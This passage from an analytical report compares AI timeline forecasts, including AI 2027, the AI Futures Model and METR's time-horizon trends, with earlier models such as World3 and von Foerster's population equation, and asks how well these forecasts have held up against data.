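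The condition also makes the forecast harder to check. On a strict reading, it failed when OpenAI paused its training in August 2026, because AI was no longer progressing as fast as was technically feasible. If no automated coder has appeared by 2031, AI Futures could point to the pauses, while critics could answer that they lasted only a few weeks. The forecasters could avoid most of this argument by saying in advance how they will count a pause. For example, they might delay the predicted date by one month for each month in which the leading company stops its largest training runs, and by less if smaller experiments continue.

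## What happened to earlier forecasts from models of this kind?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens at MIT, concluded that growth in population and industry would stop within a hundred years unless people changed course. AI Futures attached a similar condition to its forecast half a century later. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published an equation for world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Both of these earlier forecasts can now be compared with decades of data.

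### World3 and its standard run

The main stocks in World3, the book's model, are population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) describe two reinforcing loops that drive growth in the model. A larger population leads to more births 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital allows more investment in further capital.

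An important balancing loop involves non-renewable resources. As the stock shrinks, each further unit takes more capital to extract, which leaves less for growing food, running schools and hospitals, and replacing worn-out factories. In the *standard run*, which continues twentieth-century patterns, this eventually makes industrial output fall, and food and population follow. The modellers' 1974 technical report gives a population of six billion in 2000 and a peak of seven billion in 2030. The figure for 2000 was only about 3 percent too low, but the world passed seven billion around 2011 and now has about 8.3 billion people.

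The book contains eleven other scenarios. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) describes the ones that later researchers have tested. If the world starts with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. The *comprehensive technology* scenario adds cleaner production, larger harvests and more efficient use of resources, but the cost of the technology eventually causes a decline. Only the *stabilized world* scenario, in which people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, avoids a decline.

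Doubling the resources achieves so little because the model's economy uses them at a growing rate. The book illustrates this with chromium. At a constant rate of use, the reserves known in 1972 would last about 420 years. With use growing by 2.6 percent a year, they would last 95 years, and reserves five times as large would last only 154 years.

*The Limits to Growth* called its graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" and meant them to show general tendencies, so it is unfair to blame the book for failing to predict the exact year of a peak. Herrington points out that it also never predicted that resources would run out by 1990, although some critics claimed it did. But the book did make a confident forecast, which Nordhaus (1992) quotes in *Lethal Model 2*: population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest" if the present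 system does not change in any major way. A RAND critique, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model.

### Nordhaus's objection

The economist William Nordhaus complained in a 1973 article, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, that not a single relationship in Forrester's earlier and smaller world model came from data or empirical studies. Economists also objected that models of this kind left out prices and continuing technical progress.

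Forrester, Low and Mass replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had misread the model. They said he had taken its equation linking birth rates to material living standards, kept food, crowding and pollution constant, and compared the resulting curve with data from real countries, where all three vary. When Forrester ran the complete model, the relation between birth rates and living standards looked broadly like the data. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the models, recounts this exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

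The reply addresses the birth-rate example but not the whole objection. Bardi argues that the modellers did calibrate to historical data, but accepts that they did no rigorous fitting, because they wanted insight more than predictions. In a later book, *Groping in the dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), Donella Meadows expressed relatively high confidence in World3's feedback loops but described some of its numbers as "pure guesses".

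Technical progress matters more, because adding it can reverse the result. Nordhaus showed this in 1992 with a simple growth model in which labour accounts for 60 percent of output, capital for 20 percent, and land and natural resources for 10 percent each. Population grows by 1 percent a year, the amount of land stays the same, and the supply of resources falls by 0.5 percent a year. If technical progress is h percent a year, output per person grows by

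(h − 0.25)/0.8 percent a year.

The table shows the result after a century, with output per person starting at 100.

| Technical progress per year | Output per person after 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 73 |
| 0.25 percent | 100 |
| 1 percent | 255 |
| 2 percent | 891 |

Nordhaus puts historical technical progress in developed countries at about 1 to 2 percent a year, at least four times what this model needs to avoid a decline. In his view, World3 in effect assumed none. The modellers did test better technology, but mostly as one-off improvements, which growing demand uses up just as it would use up a larger stock of chromium. Herrington adds that the 2004 version of the comprehensive technology scenario assumes progress of 4 percent a year and still ends in a decline, so technical progress doesn't prevent a decline in every model.

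Nordhaus's own result also depends on a structural assumption, the Cobb-Douglas form. If resources are harder to replace than that form implies, their scarcity holds growth back more and more. He accepted that theory couldn't settle how much substitution is possible and that someone would have to measure it.

Economists made a similar argument about prices. When a resource becomes expensive, people have a reason to save it, look for more of it or find a substitute, but World3 has no prices to trigger any of this. Herrington answers that real prices don't work so well, since governments still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. But Randers, who co-wrote the book, admitted in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed, which is roughly what the economists had expected.

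### Fifty years of data

In papers from 2008, 2012 and 2014, Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared three of the 1972 scenarios with world data and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington used the 2004 version of World3 and added the scenario with double resources. She compared ten variables, in most cases from 1990 to the late 2010s, and counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, allowing ties.

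| Scenario | How it ends | Error in population | Error in human welfare | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from lack of resources | −6% | −4% | 4 |
| Double resources | Collapse from pollution | −5% | −2% | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline | −5% | −1% | 7 |
| Stabilized world | No collapse | −11% | −1% | 3 |

The errors are for the latest year with data, and a minus sign means the model was too low. Herrington calls the overall agreement a testament to the modellers' work, but it is very little help in choosing between the scenarios. Population is 5 percent too low in both the double resources and comprehensive technology scenarios, yet civilisation collapses in the first and declines gently in the second. As Herrington notes, these two scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so earlier data can't be used to distinguish them.

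Some of the agreement also came from fitting the model and the data to each other. The modellers had adjusted World3 to data up to 1990, and Herrington rescaled several of her data series so that they matched the model's curves in 1990 or a later year. The comparison therefore tests the model's forecasts over about three decades, and over less time for some variables.

Rates of change are a harder test, and World3 did worse on them. By the last years of the comparison, food per person was falling in all four scenarios but still rising in the real world, even though the scenarios' levels were only 10 to 15 percent too low. An earlier version of the model did worse still, projecting a steep fall in food per person that did not happen. According to Nordhaus, the main scenario in the 1992 sequel had food per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40 percent over the next three decades.

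For pollution, the result depends on the measure. Herrington used two, carbon dioxide in the air and discarded plastic. Pollution in the standard run was 20 percent too low by one measure and 59 percent too high by the other.

Nebel and colleagues used a computer search to adjust up to 35 of World3's parameters to fit data on eight variables, most of which had 50 years of data. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent, from 0.33 in the standard run to 0.27, where zero would be a perfect match. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short.

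After the recalibration, the typical error in yearly growth of food per person is larger than the average growth itself, and slightly larger than before. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The recalibration raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75 to 102 percent. It also lengthened the delay before pollution causes harm from 20 years to more than 110, which moved the pollution peak about half a century later.

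Nebel and colleagues repeated the search from several starting values and got different estimates of the stock of resources in 1900, with similar errors. So the data don't show how large the stock was, even though its size decides whether pollution or a shortage of resources ends growth in World3. Nebel and colleagues also found that the standard run fit the data slightly better than the double-resources run, while Herrington found the opposite with much the same data.

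Nebel and colleagues write that World3's equations hold only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise the economy in a collapse. The fit to past growth is therefore weak evidence of how steep a decline would be. But the scenarios have now begun to diverge, so the next ten years of data should be a better test than the last fifty.

### A date for infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, needed only one stock. They argued that most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth, but people cooperate to overcome such limits. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. They fitted this idea to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years and got

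N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026 (also von Foerster's birthday). This is the solution of the power-law equation used earlier for AI research, with a feedback exponent of about 2.01. At that value, each doubling of the population takes about half as long as the one before.

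The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The formula's margin of error is too small to explain the miss. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date to within about five and a half years, but moving it to 2032 and keeping the other constants the same still gives a 2020 population of almost 15 billion.

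For over thirty years, the formula's population figures were too low. Its figure for 1995 was within about 1 percent of the true population, even though the relation behind it had stopped holding in the 1960s, within a few years of publication. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in that decade and has since fallen below 1 percent. The formula implied growth of 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020.

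Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, with the average falling from about five in the early 1960s to fewer than two and a half by 2020. For most of history, better technology had fed more people, and more people had produced more inventions. Once people in richer and better-educated societies chose to have smaller families, further progress no longer led to faster population growth. No one could have estimated the strength of this effect from earlier data, because nothing like it had yet happened worldwide.

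### From population to world output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a similar equation to world economic output since 10,000 BC. Output may suit the idea better than population, because a rich society can spend more on research even if its families are small.

He also added random shocks, which carry forward into later growth. With an exponent of 2, for example, a plague that reduced output by 10 percent would lengthen the remaining time until infinite output by about 11 percent. The model therefore gives a spread of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047.

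Roodman saw the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. He pointed out that growth in recent decades had been slower than one would expect from the model. The slower growth could be bad luck, which the model's random shocks allow for. But the relation between output and growth may also have changed, as it did for population, and the shocks don't allow for that.

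AI could restore the old relation if extra income bought more AI workers, because low birth rates would matter less. This is a reasonable argument for taking Roodman's equation seriously, but it is based on what we know about AI, not on how well the equation fits the past.

Von Foerster's formula fitted many centuries of data and then failed because people began to behave differently. World3 has matched some variables for decades, but so have versions of it that project very different futures. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence about the future unless rival models would have fitted worse and there is reason to think the same relations will continue. Tracking a relation directly, instead of the total it produces, can also reveal a failure earlier. Von Foerster's equation required population growth to speed up as the population rose, but by the mid-1970s it was slowing, about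 twenty years before the equation's population figures became too high.

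## How well have the AI models forecast so far, and have simpler methods done better?

Hardly any of the headline dates from AI models have arrived yet. Davidson's median is 2043, GATE with median parameters gives 2034, and the AI Futures Project's dates run from 2027 into the 2030s. The date of one older, simpler forecast has passed. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

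The models also make predictions for the years before their milestones, and some of those years have passed. People can compare the predicted compute, time horizons and company revenue with the actual figures, and in November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI speeds up research at one company. GATE's default run is already far off on investment in AI.

### New inputs for the Full Takeoff Model

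According to AI Futures, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave a date of 2040, a few years before the median he published. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A rough calculation shows how inputs can move a date this far. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP was about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the time. Closing that gap would take 23 years, until around 2045, at half an order of magnitude a year, his average for the last part of the increase. It would take a little over ten years, until around 2033, at 13-fold a year, the growth in effective compute that Kwa assumed for January 2026.

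Nobody knows yet whether the new date is right, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. The original forecast was too slow on the two inputs that people could check within three years. Some of that error comes from the model itself, because Davidson wrote its rules for investment. But he cared most about the speed of takeoff, which has not been tested against data.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for many steps on the way to superintelligence, so readers can check the scenario long before it ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

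In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which by a simple count is a third of the predicted pace.

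Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. METR's 80 percent time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but they were well behind the forecasters' first published curve, which contained an error. Compute was mostly on pace. The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real bugs in software projects. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent.

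Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace overall. *AI 2027* places the takeoff between January 2027 and January 2028, 21 to 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which pushed the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

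The overall grade depends a lot on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the graders averaged within categories first, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. A plain average of all 15 gave 75 percent, and the median was 84 percent. In a July 2026 note, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their grade to about 75 percent as more data came in. The next month, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent after dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks.

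The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The graders themselves estimated that AI's speedup of research was progressing at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project (2026) replied that this grade was arguably too harsh. It had written the scenario before METR published its experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools, so it overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The actual speedup took most of the year to reach the level where the scenario had started.

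That explains the low grade but doesn't remove the error, since someone who misjudges the present will usually misjudge the near future too. The objection also concerns the one quantity the takeoff depends on, so a scenario can be right about revenue and data centres and still be wrong about whether AI will accelerate AI research.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It found reality only about a month behind the scenario, with essentially everything predicted for August 2025 true by the end of September. These early predictions were mainly descriptive, for example that AI agents would impress people but often bungle tasks, and the review calls them the easiest to verify.

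The later descriptions have a more mixed record. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project counted most of the scenario's section on mid-2026 as a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or given compute the priority that the scenario described. The scenario was about right on China's lag behind the best American models, which was roughly seven months instead of the predicted six. The leading American company was up to two months ahead of its American rivals, while the scenario had predicted three to nine. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in one survey of the public.

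The scenario projected that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI was near $70 billion. The AI 2027 model also implied an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year, which is longer than METR can measure reliably.

### How a redesign added five years

With Lifland's median parameters, the time-horizon method behind *AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 puts it in December 2031. AI Futures breaks down the difference roughly as follows.

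| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Weaker effect of early automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years in the first row came from 80 percent time horizons growing more slowly in the meantime than the forecasters had expected. The rest came mostly from changes in how they modeled AI research and what they assumed about its inputs.

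The largest change was to how the model treated early automation. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, the old method had software improving twice as fast forever, whereas in Jones's equation the growth rate drifts back towards its original level. AI Futures hadn't noticed that its old method assumed a permanent increase. The old method also overestimated how much systems halfway to a superhuman coder would speed up research, partly because of a coding error and partly because of how it interpolated between today's AI and that milestone.

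The five-year gap also depends on assuming that, in the old method, each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. With steady exponential growth, the old method gives September 2028, and the gap shrinks to 3.25 years.

Changing the same assumption in the new model has an even larger effect. With Kokotajlo's other parameters, switching to steady growth delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon instead doubles about every four months, as it has recently, the forecast with steady growth is 2030.

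These changes look right as corrections to the reasoning, but it is harder to say that they improved the forecast. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the new model conflicted with his intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away, and that he had mostly relied on the model. He also thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, because he expected companies to run out of room to keep scaling up reinforcement learning so rapidly.

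### Dates move earlier again in 2026

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The August update changed the dates only slightly but added two ways of setting the compute requirement that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates company revenue, and the other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding.

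The AI Futures Project describes a simple version of the coding method with three parameters. If u is the factor by which AI speeds up coding today and d is a doubling time in months, then after t months the factor is

1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Subtracting 1 from the factor leaves only the gain from AI, which is the quantity that doubles. Kokotajlo's medians were a factor of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a factor of 20 for the automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.6 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date becomes late 2027.

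Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and coding speed all gave similar dates. So did adjusting the *AI 2027* timeline to the observed pace of progress, which put the automated coder in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It seems a fairly weak reason, since the same few people chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland saw the simple coding model's output before he set the same inputs in the full model.

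Two other August changes had opposite effects. The model now assumes that a company must train a new AI system before it benefits from better software, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Based on early results from a new test of research taste, Lifland also raised his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how valuable the best researchers' taste is (4 times a typical researcher's, up from 3.7).

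### METR's findings at Anthropic

The largest revision came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR found benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

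In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's contribution to the acceleration, which METR had guessed was perhaps 80 percent. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent.

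The same figure changes the assessment of *AI 2027*. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Under the forecasters' earlier rule that half of AI progress comes from software and half from compute, this makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimate that reality is five months ahead of the scenario on research speed-up, the measure on which it had been furthest behind in February.

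All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for this had been about 2030. The forecasters used several methods, most of them much simpler than their model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
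| Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in software research per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

For the last row, they kept the model's equations and parameter ranges but used only the runs with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. These runs reach the milestone early because their AI usually has better research taste already and then automates more of the work. When the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates get later. Very few of the original runs pass the first filter, so the February date comes from runs that the model's makers had considered very unlikely three months before.

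How badly the August model failed depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3-fold to 3-fold. At 1.3, AI's share of the speed-up would be a factor of about 1.24, and there would be little failure to explain. That factor is also within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models, thezvi adds, could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the growth rate. The case for a lasting acceleration rests partly on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

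Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks too much is missing from the report, and notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR also wants far more concrete evidence.

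The redactions make the 1.7 an unreliable basis for rebuilding a forecast. But part of the August miss probably came from poor data, not from the equations. Anthropic published a risk report that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also saw a private version, thinks the public one understated the acceleration. Forecasters outside the company could not have known this.

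### Will a superhuman coder arrive in January 2027?

The January 2027 date will probably pass without a superhuman coder. METR found that people still direct Anthropic's research and use AI mostly as an assistant. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This evidence is indirect because it concerns research as a whole, and an AI could in principle match the best engineers at coding while people still chose the experiments.

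Productivity is a closer measure. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months before. In Kokotajlo's simple coding model, an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, which is less than one more doubling away. But the 12 is self-reported, and Kokotajlo put the true speed-up at 2 when Anthropic's survey average was 4. The superhuman coder is also a harder milestone than the automated coder.

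If one arrives later in 2027, as the November forecasts suggest, the AI 2027 model will have been wrong by less than a year and its more careful successor by about four years. The older model would have been partly lucky, because it got its early date by overstating the effect of early automation, and the actual effect then turned out to be larger than the corrected model allowed.

Some writers doubt that the milestone is so close. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the forecasts wrongly equate performance on benchmarks with performance at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much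 more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implies.

Naam leaves out most of Anthropic's data because the company has not released figures in the same detail, so he and METR describe different companies. They also describe different things, since METR's doubled rate refers to scores on well-specified tests, which could rise quickly while AI still struggles with messy projects. If Naam's pattern also holds at Anthropic, the November forecasts are probably too early, because a superhuman researcher would have to handle messy projects too.

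### Trend lines, surveys and panels

METR's original trend line, with one doubling every seven months, is about as simple as a forecast can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about one hour in February 2025, so the line gives 1.8 hours for August 2025 and 3.3 hours for February 2026. METR measured 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. (A later correction to METR's method lowers some recent values by up to 20 percent, which doesn't change the picture.)

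The long-run line, which doubles every seven months, was therefore much too slow. The AI 2027 forecasters assumed doubling every 4.5 months before any further acceleration, which gives 2.5 and 6.3 hours, closer but still too low. Doubling every four months gives 8 hours for February. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seven-month line reaches a month of work (167 hours) in mid-2029, and the 4.5-month line reaches it by late 2027.

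Some forecasters rely on judgement instead. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen in AI in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses their answers. Like *AI 2027*, the respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a top score of 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81. The AI Futures Project notes that they also expected AI companies to earn only about half of their actual revenue. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was clearly more accurate.

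Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd when he extended existing trends in March 2025. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when they predict something in six months, it should be expected in six to 18. He chose this rule after seeing the results, so the next 18 months will be a fairer test of it.

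Long-range forecasting panels give much later dates than the models. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert puts AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The report defines AGI strictly, requiring AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the dates listed in July 2026 were October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

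| Forecast | Made | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 | 1988 | Wrong |
| Full Takeoff Model: about 2040 | 2023 | Not due, inputs too slow, now about 2030 |
| METR's seven-month line: 3.3-hour horizon in February 2026 | 2025 | About 12 hours |
| *AI 2027*: $18 billion in revenue for the leading company in 2025 | April 2025 | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5 percent |
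| AI 2027 model: superhuman coder in January 2027 | April 2025 | Unlikely to be met |
| AI Digest survey: 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | 2025 | 81 percent |
| AI Futures Model: superhuman coder in December 2031 | December 2025 | Not due, forecasters now expect it sooner |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: AGI in 2050 | Spring 2026 | Not due |
| Metaculus: first general AI in October 2032 | July 2026 | Not due |
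| AI Futures Model: under 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | August 2026 | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 |

### Has the extra structure helped?

The more elaborate models have shown little sign so far of forecasting better than well-chosen trend lines. *AI 2027* predicted time horizons better than METR's trend line with a seven-month doubling time, but mainly because its forecasters gave weight to the faster recent trend and allowed for further acceleration. A trend line with a four-month doubling time would have achieved most of that improvement without any feedback loops. The revenue forecast was also on track, but a trend line would have done about as well, because leading AI companies' revenue had been growing about fourfold a year, according to AI Futures.

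The loops should matter most for how much AI speeds up its own development, which is where the AI Futures Model was furthest off, if METR is right. Kwa's smaller model seems to do no better. With the example values used earlier, about 57 percent of research tasks would be automated by November 2026, and software research would be only about 1.2 times as productive as without AI. Even 90 percent automation would make it only 1.7 times as productive. METR's estimate implies a speed-up of that size for AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from extra chips.

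A trend line can't fail this test because it doesn't include the causes of faster progress, but that is a poor reason to prefer it. Someone with only METR's trend line would have seen time horizons grow faster than expected without knowing whether better algorithms, more chips or work done by AI was responsible. AI Futures could at least identify the assumption that had failed, although it has not settled which parameters or equations to change.

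Adding structure to the models has also not kept their dates stable. Adding realistic obstacles moved the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2031, and then one report from inside a single company brought the date for a harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, forward to 2027. Lifland adds a few years to allow for unknown mistakes, which has worked unevenly. In 2025 his overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028, and as late as August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November his forecast for a harder milestone was three years earlier than 2030.

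## Can the available data show which model is right?

Forecasts that move by years within a few months suggest that the data constrain the models only loosely. A dispute over the timelines model behind *AI 2027* gives an idea of how loosely. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The forecasters replied later that year in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted some of the criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they rejected the verdict that the model was bad.

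Most of the argument concerns the simpler of the two April 2025 methods, which extends METR's trend in 80 percent time horizons.

### Do the doublings get faster?

titotal mainly attacked the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon may take 10 percent less time than the one before. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, separates this from the effect of AI speeding up research, which the method adds on top. The forecasters offered only a few short arguments for faster doublings and used the figure of 10 percent without any range.

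If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction a, then infinitely many doublings take T/a months in total. The result therefore depends heavily on a. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if a is 5 percent, 45 months if it is 10 percent and 30 months if it is 15 percent.

The starting horizon does not appear in this formula. titotal pointed out that an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes, even though it starts about 36 doublings behind. The forecasters replied that the doubling time should depend on how long the horizon already is, so a curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds should also start with a much longer doubling time. Under the 10 percent rule, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the infinite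 horizon would be more than 160 years away. This resolves titotal's objection, but it doesn't show whether to use 5, 10 or 15 percent.

One of the forecasters' original arguments for faster doublings was wrong, and they withdrew it. They had noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model, and took this as a sign of acceleration. But if the older models were finished long before their release, the time between finished models was longer than the time between releases, so progress was slower than it looked.

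They kept two other arguments and now think they gave too little weight to faster doublings. The first argument, described earlier, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. AI Futures Project adds that this depends on measuring a task's length by the time people need to do it, as METR does. If length meant the number of steps, there would always be a task too hard for any given AI.

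Lifland tests the idea by imagining human programmers who run 100 times as fast. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 2 percent chance of completing a task. If a fast programmer can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, above the 80 percent needed to meet the horizon. He isn't certain that real systems would behave this way. An AI's success rate might still fall below 80 percent on extremely long tasks.

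The other argument is that long tasks all depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks together. Short tasks depend more on scattered pieces of specialised knowledge. Lifland tried to estimate this effect without looking at what his numbers would imply for the model. His guesses about tasks of hours and weeks implied that each doubling is 7 percent easier than the last, while his guesses about weeks and years implied 30 percent. For the next model he chose a median of 8 percent, partly because 30 percent fits past data badly.

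Both arguments make it plausible that the doublings will speed up at some point, but they provide very little evidence about how much. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months when each doubling is 7 percent shorter than the last, and after 15 months when each is 30 percent shorter.

### Many curves through the same points

When titotal wrote the critique, METR's series had 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and found that both fitted almost equally well, although one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other had a horizon of a few months at that date.

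titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend by giving reasons to trust some data points more than others, and endorsed none of them. The table shows when each reaches the time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| How time horizons grow | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
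| AI 2027 method with faster doublings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
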